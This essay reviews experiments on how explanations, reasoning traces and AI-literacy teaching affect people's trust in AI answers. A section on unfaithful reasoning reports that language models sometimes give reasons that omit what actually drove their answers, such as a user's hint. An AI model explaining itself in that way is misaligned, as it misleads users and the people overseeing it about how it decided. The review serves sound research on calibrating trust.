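Some evidence suggests that explaining nuclear power does make people more willing to accept it. In the experiment by Kerr and colleagues, a persuasive text about a new power station won more support than a balanced one. An article in IAEA Bulletin (1990) reports that the American industry's national advertising in 1989 tested five times better than the norm for corporate advertising. But the industry wasn't asking viewers of those ads to live near the waste, and an ad can succeed without teaching anyone anything. One of the industry's commercials from the period compared the price of foreign oil to a roller coaster, an argument about the benefits of nuclear power that doesn't require any understanding of reactors.

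The strongest case I know of in favour of knowledge comes from South Korea.

In 2017 the government asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For about a month they studied material from supporters and opponents, then met for a weekend to question experts and discuss what they had learned. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 37% to 60% by the end.

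Much of that rise came from undecided people making up their minds. At the start, 36% were undecided and 28% were against, so 57% of those with an opinion were already in favour. By the end, that share was only slightly higher. The study also had no comparison group that went without the material, and news during those weeks could have influenced the participants.

The citizens' other answers are more relevant to warranted trust. Although most wanted to finish the two reactors, 53% also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, and only about 10% wanted to expand it. A general rise in enthusiasm for nuclear power wouldn't produce that combination. The citizens treated a particular project and the technology as separate questions, though this doesn't prove that they judged well, because nobody knows the right answers to such decisions. They could also hear each side's claims challenged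 by people who wanted to prove them wrong, which the Nevada ads never offered.

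## Explanations of single AI answers

The South Korean citizens heard claims challenged by people who wanted to disprove them. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets an answer and reasons that all support it, from the same source. These single-answer explanations are easier to test than explanations of AI in general, because researchers can know which answers are right.

### Why reasons persuade

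Giving reasons for an AI answer can make it more convincing, whether it is right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on why this happens.

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. This is sensible with humans, because it is hard to improvise a detailed explanation without the relevant knowledge. A plumber who can say why the boiler failed probably knows more about boilers than one who only names a price. But a language model can explain a wrong answer in as much detail as a right one. Like the polished interface that Jacovi and colleagues describe, the explanation can stay just as impressive when the underlying model gets worse.

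Fluent text can also make readers feel that they understand. Psychologists cited by Kim and colleagues found that people often accept explanations with little content, or with content that experts consider irrelevant. Readers rely more on such surface features when they lack time or knowledge. Training may make this worse, because developers tune language models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed replies whether or not the detail would help them find a mistake.

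Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people tend to skip checking an explanation when checking takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves. A patient who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together can see at a glance that the reply is well organised, but might need an afternoon to find out whether its pharmacology is correct.

### Experiments before chatbots

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one, such as asking to go first at the photocopier "because I need to make copies". *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty explanations from software similarly increase trust. Thirty people tried a prototype app that made nutrition recommendations. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third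 got explanations that conveyed no information. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, although groups of about ten people are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment in which the AI assistant was really a random number generator. It asked 162 people to sort items into two categories, in tasks where it was hard to tell which answer was right. Some participants saw only the assistant's choices, while others also saw explanations that an algorithm had produced to justify whatever the assistant had picked. Those who saw explanations switched to the assistant's answer more often, felt more confident and reported more trust. The explanations couldn't have helped them judge the answers, because the algorithm justified right and wrong choices in the same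 way.

Real explanations of a working AI can have a similar effect. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people agree with an AI more, whether or not it was correct. The task also mattered. Sadeghi and colleagues note that participants were up to three times as likely to say they had mostly ignored the AI when judging whether a review was positive or negative as when answering law school admission test questions. People can judge a review for themselves, so they have less use for advice or reasons to accept it.

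Not every experiment found this. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had 300 people predict either who would reoffend or who had a high income. They worked with no AI, an AI's prediction, or a prediction and a short rule explaining it. Each person judged 50 cases and learned the true answer after each one. People could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but the explanations made no significant difference to how well they could tell.

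Explanations clearly did harm in a study of hiring. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an AI's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Explanations hardly changed how closely people followed the accurate scores, but they made people stay closer to the inaccurate ones, which hurt the applicants the AI had underrated.

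Averages across studies can hide such differences. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, mostly of older kinds of AI, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. If both follow a bell curve, a system one standard deviation more explainable than average would be at about the 58th percentile for trust. This modest correlation would appear whether explanations helped people recognise good systems or only made all systems more appealing. Two thirds of the studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, which can't separate these effects.

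Atf and Lewis also describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool for tracking their carbon footprints. The residents valued its detailed account of data sources, calculations and limitations, but that account hardly affected whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted the tool mostly because they believed researchers had made it, not a company seeking profit.

### Explanations designed to mislead

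In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested what happens when somebody tries to get a bad system approved, which nobody was doing in the studies so far. They built a model that predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. It used race and gender, which law students had said such a model should never use, and ignored previous failures to appear in court and previous jail time, which the students had said it should use.

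Lakkaraju and Bastani then wrote several descriptions of the model as simple if-then rules, each of which matched its predictions at least 97% of the time. A description can match a model's predictions without mentioning the facts the model uses if it mentions other facts that correlate with them. Suppose that in one town everyone north of the river rents their home and everyone south of it owns theirs. If a model refuses bail to renters, a description saying that it refuses bail to people who live north of the river will match its decision for every defendant from the town. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even a description that matches a model perfectly can mislead in this way.

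Next, 41 law students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the descriptions and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The real rules | 9% |
| Description with race and gender, and with jail and court record | 10% |
| Description with none of these | 70% |
| Description with jail and court record but without race and gender | 88% |

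The groups had only about ten students each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The students looked for race and gender in the explanations, rejected the model when they found them, and mostly accepted it when they didn't. A defender of explanation would want them to do exactly this, but the check failed because the person providing the explanation chose what went into it. When six other students could explore the model's behaviour, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it.

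These descriptions covered a whole model, but the same method would work for a single decision. For example, a bank could blame a loan refusal on a short credit history when the actual reason was the applicant's postcode.

### When language models explain themselves

The older systems gave reasons only if somebody added a tool to produce them, but language models give them by default, in ordinary language. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of these reasons on 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. For each question, they saw a reply from an assistant named Theta, which the researchers had prepared in 2024 using ChatGPT and Perplexity, a chatbot that cites web pages. Half the replies gave the wrong answer, half included reasons, and half included links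 to sources, in every combination. The discernment scores in the table come from applying the formula for d′ to the published acceptance rates.

| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Answer and reasons | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Answer, reasons and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

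Discernment is negative in the first two rows because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible. Reasons made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. They may have improved discernment slightly, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. People rated the reasons for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones, at 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7 on average. Reasons also discouraged follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave only an answer, 65% of participants said they would probably ask one, compared with 28% when it also gave reasons.

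Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Most links led to accurate and relevant pages, so a reader who followed one could often find the mistake, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time and people who didn't gave it 24%, though those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, and one called their absence "a red flag". Someone who doesn't click can't tell a link to an irrelevant page from a good one. Adding reasons to sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% to 77%, which undid most of the benefit.

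Some of Theta's mistakes were visible in the text. In one reply it said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Three of the 12 wrong answers with reasons contradicted themselves like this within 180 words, and none of the right ones did. People accepted 70% of the self-contradictory replies and 83% of the other wrong replies with reasons. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, and three questions are too few to be sure that they explain the difference.

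Professional training offers limited protection against unwarranted trust. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays with suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a written explanation as well, 20 with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and 20 with both the explanation and the heat map.

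Participants' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the AI was wrong, participants who had only a written explanation were right about 6 percentage points less often than with a heat map, and 7 points less often than with both. They liked the written explanations best. They also thought the AI was less accurate with heat maps than with text, although every version was right equally often.

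Three radiologists had separately rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation can accurately describe a real shadow on the lung and then attribute it to the wrong disease. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation was comparatively accurate, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. This is a problem for anyone who judges an answer by spot-checking the reasons. A doctor who looks for the shadow and finds it may wrongly feel that the diagnosis has been checked too.

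The combination of text and heat map did best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion, raising accuracy by about 6 points over no explanation. Two explanations of the same suggestion can disagree, for example when the text describes one part of the lung and the heat map highlights another. Such disagreements may have helped participants notice that something was wrong.

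### Which flaws readers notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to flaws in an AI's reasoning. They used 400 moral situations, each with a picture, a short text and an AI's step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some arguments intact and altered others by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Each of 800 people read one argument and said whether it contained an error, whether they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

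| Argument | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers were fairly good at noticing contradictions and inventions, and their trust fell by about a point when an argument contained one. On average, trust moved in the right direction and fell most for the flaws that readers noticed most, although, as Park and colleagues emphasise, people often trusted flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion. Readers' main weakness was missing steps, which six in ten overlooked. These were also the most common flaw in the real arguments that the researchers examined from six AI models.

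Confident phrases such as "without doubt" also cut the odds that readers would report an error by about 39%, compared with more neutral wording. They did not make readers trust the system any more, so measuring trust alone would have made the confident tone look harmless. The experiment probably overstates how many flaws people notice in daily life, because it asked everyone directly whether there was an error, which few chatbots do.

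### Reasons that do not describe the computation

Readers in these experiments could check an explanation for contradictions or factual errors, but not for whether it matched what had happened inside the AI. When a chatbot gives reasons for an answer, it generates more text, and that text may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation unfaithful when it doesn't. For example, a model might choose an answer because the user hinted at it, then write a paragraph about the evidence without mentioning the hint.

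Palod and colleagues cite several reasons to doubt that reasoning traces are an exception, even though the model writes them before its final answer and uses them in producing it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models don't always say in their reasoning what influenced their answers. Other researchers found that whether a trace is correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is, and that traces can improve answers without making sense to a reader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also generally don't show chatbot users the full trace, only what appears to be a summary.

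How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. An unfaithful explanation can help someone judge an answer if it gives them something to check. Similarly, a mathematical proof is good evidence for a theorem even if the mathematician first guessed the result, because readers can check each step. But someone who wants to know whether a bail model uses race needs a faithful explanation, because checking the stated reasons against the defendant's file would not reveal that the model had used something else.

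A faithful explanation doesn't always help people judge an AI's answer. An explanation showing that a model chose an answer because the user seemed to want it would give good reason for doubt. But a faithful account of millions of multiplications wouldn't help a lay reader judge the answer.

### Testing reasoning traces

Palod and colleagues directly tested whether reasoning traces help people judge answers. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Most participants could follow an argument about such a problem but couldn't solve it. All saw answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

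The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it by another model. The fourth group saw a justification by a different model, which had been told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth saw that model's arguments for and against the answer.

The paper reports recall (the share of right answers that people accepted) and precision (the share of accepted answers that were right). Since half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted is recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. With a full trace, for instance, recall was 76.0% and precision 57.9%, so people accepted about 55% of wrong answers. Discernment and threshold are calculated from the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

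| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| One-sided justification | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but by these figures reasoning traces helped too. With a trace, people accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. Their discernment was about three times as high as with no explanation, and slightly higher than with arguments for and against. The paper calls traces and one-sided justifications "persuasive but not informative". Both were persuasive, in that people accepted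 answers more readily when they saw one, but the traces were also informative. Arguments for and against improved discernment by about as much without lowering the threshold for accepting an answer.

The paper's other results support this reading. A second table gives slightly different rates for traces, 75% and 54%, but there too people accepted hardly any more wrong answers than with no explanation (54%). In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between problems, people judged correctly almost equally often with traces and with arguments for and against (an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference). The paper also states that arguments for and against were the only explanation to reduce "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in its own figures false trust was lower with every kind of explanation (41% to 44%) than with none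 (47%).

The sample is too small to settle the matter, because each rate in the table rests on about 96 judgements. If we treat these as independent, the gain in d′ from seeing a trace could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.90, and the gain from arguments for and against anywhere from −0.17 to 0.86. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made several of the judgements. The experiment therefore leaves open whether traces help. In the paper's statistical model, people judged correctly more often with arguments for and against than with no explanation (p = 0.032), but a simpler comparison in the same paper could not rule out a difference of zero.

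The firmest result is that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided justification as with arguments for and against (p = 0.017). Participants also liked the justifications best. They said that 83% of the justifications helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57% of the traces. Yet R1 wrote the traces while reaching its answers, whereas the justifications came from a model that had not produced the answers and had only been told to defend them. People seem to have rated explanations on clarity, which is easier to judge than whether an explanation is a true account of the AI's reasoning.

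### Why an untidy explanation may help

The ratings also suggest that participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace unhelpful. We can work out from the published percentages that they called the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. When they called it helpful, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones.

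These numbers are small, and participants rated the traces after deciding, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. But the pattern fits the other experiments. A raw trace contains hesitations, second thoughts and dead ends, which, like Theta's contradictions, can alert a reader that something has gone wrong. A summary removes most of these. Discernment was lower with summaries than with full traces, though this difference could also be due to chance. If the difference is real, companies that show users a summary instead of the full trace are removing some of the most useful evidence.

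Hardly anyone will read a full trace, which can run to thousands of words. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built two interactive displays that divide a trace into labelled stages and let readers open the details. In a test with 18 people, both displays helped users summarise the model's strategy more accurately and with less effort than the raw text did. The displays help people understand the trace, but they could still make it harder to judge the model's reliability if a neat diagram makes muddled reasoning look orderly.

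### Arguments for and against

Presenting the case for and against an answer is a promising remedy because readers can compare the two. The case against a wrong answer can include a real mistake, while the case against a right one has to rely on mistakes that might have happened. In an example from Palod and colleagues, most of the objections to a correct calculus solution were of this second kind, such as that someone might misapply the symmetry rule or forget to halve the result. A reader who can't do the calculus may still notice that none of these objections is a claim that the solution contains an error.

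People still accepted 47% of the wrong answers, and the benefits depended on how confident they were that they could solve the problem themselves. Among participants who thought they could solve it given more time, 64% of judgements were correct with arguments for and against, compared with 47% with no explanation. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, traces did about as well as arguments for and against (59% and 57% correct). Those who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation, getting 80% right.

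The choice between traces and two-sided arguments also depends on how often the AI is right. The two tied in the experiment because half of the answers were wrong. Traces make people accept more answers, so if people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, traces would produce more correct decisions with any AI that was right more than half the time. But if accepting a wrong answer did five times as much damage as rejecting a right one, two-sided arguments would be better until the AI was right about 83% of the time. Today's leading models would exceed that on many everyday questions, but not on every question where a mistake would do serious harm.

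Two-sided arguments can also be abused. The researchers in this experiment asked for honest objections, but a company that wanted users to accept its chatbot's answers could supply weak ones to make the answers look as if they had survived a challenge. The vaccine leaflet that mentions sore arms but leaves out a heart condition works the same way. The South Korean citizens had better protection, because the people arguing against the reactors wanted to win.

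## Teaching people how AI works

A lesson on how chatbots work reaches people before they see an answer, often from a teacher who doesn't need them to accept it, and applies to every answer they see afterwards. A chatbot's reasons for a particular answer lack these advantages. If understanding AI produces warranted trust, the effect should be clearest after such lessons.

Many educators expect that teaching people how AI works will produce warranted trust, and the same hope lies behind legal duties to teach AI literacy. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that people who don't understand how a machine learning system works have "no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it". They say calibrated trust requires knowing what a system can do, when it is likely to succeed and where it fails. In one of their proposed school units,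 children sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree and then write the rules as code. A child who has done this can see how the sorter works and which animals it will sort wrongly. Understanding how a small decision tree works is enough to know everything that calibrated trust requires. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and it is much less clear what people would learn from a lesson on its mechanism.

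### What knowledgeable people think of AI

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. For *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel polled four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users. In each group, between 64% and 74% predicted this. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products. All 36 chose the customers who knew more about AI.

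Tully and colleagues then tested people's knowledge with multiple-choice questions and mostly found the reverse. In five of their studies, the correlation between test scores and willingness to use AI (calculated here from the published statistics) ranged from −0.07 to −0.32. Undergraduates who scored lower were more willing to let a chatbot write their assignments. In a sample of 1,006 people resembling the US population, lower scorers were more willing to have an AI, instead of a human, design a business plan or think up a funny story.

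This wasn't because they thought AI was better at such things. In another of the studies, low scorers rated AI as less capable than high scorers did and were more afraid of its effects on humanity, but they were also more likely to find it magical and feel awe at it. Someone who doesn't know that software can find patterns in jokes may conclude that it has a sense of humour.

Awe doesn't make trust warranted, because a chatbot that wrote as fluently but gave worse advice would seem just as magical. If lessons remove some of the awe, people might use AI less but judge it better. The last of the seven studies offers some support for this. About half of its 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. The rest considered related tasks that don't, such as checking the outlet's sources. People were more willing to leave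 the second kind to AI, and the difference was much larger among those who knew more about AI. The difference was about 1.7 points on a seven-point scale for people one standard deviation above the average test score, and about 0.6 points for those one standard deviation below.

In Lee and See's terms, the more knowledgeable people had better resolution if AI really is better at checking sources than at writing opinion pieces. The study didn't measure that, but divided the tasks by whether people thought they required human qualities. People could be wrong about which tasks suit AI, since chatbots sometimes invent sources.

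Careless answers may also explain part of the overall pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test, and will also seem fairly keen on AI on questions where attentive people mostly prefer a human. Tully and colleagues used attention checks to catch this. Among the undergraduates, 42% failed the check, but the result held whether or not they were included.

### Tested and self-rated knowledge

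A much larger survey seems to contradict these findings. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Their report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Jersey Finance's summary of the results, *Global Study*, reports that this low trust went with low AI literacy.

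One likely reason for the disagreement is that the survey relied on people's own reports of their AI literacy, as Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* notes, while Tully and colleagues tested it. In the Rutgers survey, daily users of AI were far more confident than other people that they understood it, but did hardly any better on a quiz. People who like AI and use it every day may well say that they understand and trust it, whether or not they understand it.

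The choice of measure also affects comparisons between countries. In the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies reported more AI training and literacy than people in advanced economies. Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries using an index of AI talent based on jobs, programming activity and coursework. The United States scored far above the rest. People in higher-scoring countries viewed AI less favourably, even after the researchers allowed for income, education and life expectancy. Both results could be right, because people in emerging economies may be keener on AI and more confident about it, while more of the specialists work in rich countries. But an index of specialists is a doubtful measure of what ordinary residents know.

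Self-rating can't explain every conflicting result. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. Participants then talked to a chatbot that argued the experts had exaggerated. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the chatbot's competence less, but were more likely to end up rejecting the budget, as the chatbot's arguments favoured. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overrated their ability to judge its advice. This would fit a study described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

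Other evidence favours the educators. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reviews two earlier studies. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who said they were extremely familiar. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people with more background knowledge of AI were generally less likely to accept bad advice or reject good advice.

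We would expect the second finding if knowledge of AI improved discernment. But people who know about AI may also have had more education or more practice at weighing evidence, and these could improve their decisions on their own. To separate these effects, researchers have to teach some people how AI works and not teach others.

### A five-minute video

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos about language models, each less than five minutes long. All three shared a narrator, an introduction and a short account of how models learn from data. The first then explained how a model generates text, the second described what models are useful for, and the third presented them as possible companions.

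In the first experiment, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. Those who saw the mechanism video felt more positive about language models than those who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). The two groups did not differ reliably in how much they trusted what models write. The experiment measured only how people felt, not whether the video made them better at using language models.

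The second experiment, nine months later, also measured what people did. After watching the same videos or none, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, the invented assistant that Kim and colleagues had used. Half of Theta's replies gave the right answer. Half of the right replies and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there was completely banned.

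People who had seen the mechanism video gave the same answer as Theta 75% of the time, compared with 76% for people who had seen no video. Across all groups, people agreed with 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. That difference could be due to chance, and the questions came from the earlier experiment, whose wrong answers tended to look more plausible. Chen and colleagues didn't expect participants to know the right answers, so in their main analysis they didn't test whether any video helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

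The mechanism video did change how people responded to contradictions. Viewers accepted 57% of the self-contradictory replies, compared with about 64% in the other groups, and 87% of the consistent replies, compared with about 84%. (The figures for the other groups are estimates from the published averages.) Applying the formula for d′ to consistent and contradictory replies gives 0.96 for the mechanism group and 0.65 for the others, with almost identical thresholds of −0.66 and −0.69. Chen and colleagues suggest that the video made people more sceptical, but people who were more sceptical in general would have accepted fewer consistent replies too. It seems more likely that viewers noticed more contradictions or took them more seriously. Perhaps people who think of a chatbot as a machine that produces text are less inclined to assume it meant something sensible.

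In this experiment, rejecting contradictory replies would not have helped people avoid wrong answers, because half of those replies were right. It should help more in ordinary use, since only wrong answers contradicted themselves in Kim and colleagues' original experiment. But most of the wrong answers in that experiment were consistent, so looking for contradictions would not have exposed them.

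### Explaining why AI goes wrong

Another way to teach people about a mechanism is to explain the failures it causes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* with 500 US adults and questions about health. A comparison group of 116 saw only the usual generic disclaimer. The other 384 read a series of cards that each named a risk, showed an example health conversation and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply. Some read about risks of language models in general and others about risks specific to health. Some in each of these two groups also read about the mechanisms behind the risks, for example that models generate text by probability and that the source of a claim is often hard to trace.

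| Effect on trust | Size in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Any risk cards, compared with the disclaimer | −0.45 | < .001 |
| Health risks, compared with general risks | −0.26 | .021 |
| Adding mechanisms to the risks | −0.21 | .071 |

The risk cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Explaining the mechanisms may have lowered it a little further, but the main test was not statistically significant and a second test only just was (p = .046), so we would need a larger study to be sure. The explanations barely changed people's confidence in deciding when to use AI for health, which averaged a little under 4 out of 5 whether or not people had seen any cards.

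Zhou and colleagues describe the fall in trust as a correction. In the comparison group, the people who did worst on two questions about language models trusted the models most, and the cards brought such people's trust closer to that of the people who did best. But nobody knows whether the people who answered both questions correctly had the right amount of trust. The cards described only failures, without saying how common they were. One participant complained, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used". A patient who read only a list of a drug's side effects would probably trust the drug less, however good it was.

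Participants never had to accept or reject particular answers, so the experiment can't show whether they became better at it. Instead, they said how comfortable they would be using AI or a web search for five kinds of help. The cards made AI less attractive, relative to search, for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition. They made little difference for healthy living or for companionship, the only use for which people preferred AI. Participants seem to have distinguished between uses, but this would be good judgement only if AI were riskier than search for the first two and not for the others. Zhou and colleagues point out that some suicides have been linked to chatbots, so companionship isn't obviously safer.

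A randomised trial in Australia found a clearer difference between riskier and less risky health questions. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* analysed data from 592 adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT. Some saw an animation or a set of images meant to help them think about which health questions to ask it. Their average intention to ask riskier questions, which would normally require a clinician's interpretation, was 2.42 out of 5 with the animation and 2.69 with the images, compared with 3.12 in the comparison group. They also trusted ChatGPT less than the comparison group did, but their intention to ask less risky questions was the same.

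These lessons made people cautious about one kind of question but not the other, whereas a general loss of trust would have reduced both intentions. That is more useful than a lower trust score. However, the researchers decided which questions were risky, so participants could have followed the advice without being able to judge the risk themselves. Such advice can also go out of date. Microsoft's diagnostic system now does much better than generalists on simulated hard cases, and if ordinary chatbots catch up, a lesson that discourages people from asking for clinical interpretation could keep them from getting correct diagnoses.

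### Two lessons in schools

The studies most relevant to warranted trust taught people about AI and then had them decide which of its answers to accept. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The full text, which pupils read for about four minutes, explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), described its limitations and gave advice on using it. The other text gave only a general introduction. All the pupils then decided whether to use each of ChatGPT's solutions to eight mathematical puzzles. Four of the solutions were wrong.

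*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. It covered how language models work and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, the pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they and pupils who hadn't attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts without telling the pupils.

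In the table, "good" means a correct solution in Estonia and a complete prompt in France. Discernment and threshold come from applying the usual formulas to each group's average acceptance rates.

| Group | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, introduction only | 81% | 56% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Estonia, full text | 63% | 49% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| France, no workshop | 79% | 67% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
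| France, workshop | 74% | 52% | 0.62 | −0.35 |

The Estonian text had much the same effect as programme C in the invented example. Pupils who read it rejected 37% of ChatGPT's right solutions, compared with 19% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong solutions, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They became warier and, if anything, less discerning, although 36 pupils are too few to show that discernment fell.

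This kind of wariness does more harm as AI becomes more accurate. If the AI were right 90% of the time and pupils kept accepting right and wrong solutions each at the same rate as before, those who had read the full text would make about 62 correct decisions in 100, compared with about 77 for those who hadn't.

The pupils' own reports may help explain the result. Those who read the full text felt they had learned more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they did not feel significantly better informed about its limitations, the part most relevant to the puzzles. Pupils who took longer over a decision accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones. When pupils rejected a wrong solution, they found the right answer only 22 times out of 69, not much better than guessing from the four remaining options.

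The French results are more encouraging. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted fewer of the incomplete prompts than the other group and nearly as many of the complete ones. When they accepted an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, against 28% for the other group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. Clerc and colleagues also calculated d′ for each pupil. It averaged 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the other, but the difference was not significant (p = .150). The evidence that pupils checked more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they got better at telling good prompts from bad.

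The comparison between the groups may also be unreliable. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the session two days later. If they were less diligent than their classmates, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. Pupils in the other group had only one session, so they couldn't drop out between sessions.

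The workshop was far longer than the Estonian text, and its test was easier in one respect. A pupil can find what is missing from a prompt by comparing it with the exercise sheet, whereas finding the mistake in a puzzle's solution may require solving the puzzle. Practice is still a plausible reason for the difference, because pupils in the workshop repeatedly made predictions and saw whether they were right. Clerc and colleagues could test this by giving a third group the practice without the explanation of how language models work. If that group did as well as the others, schools could save time by leaving out the explanation.

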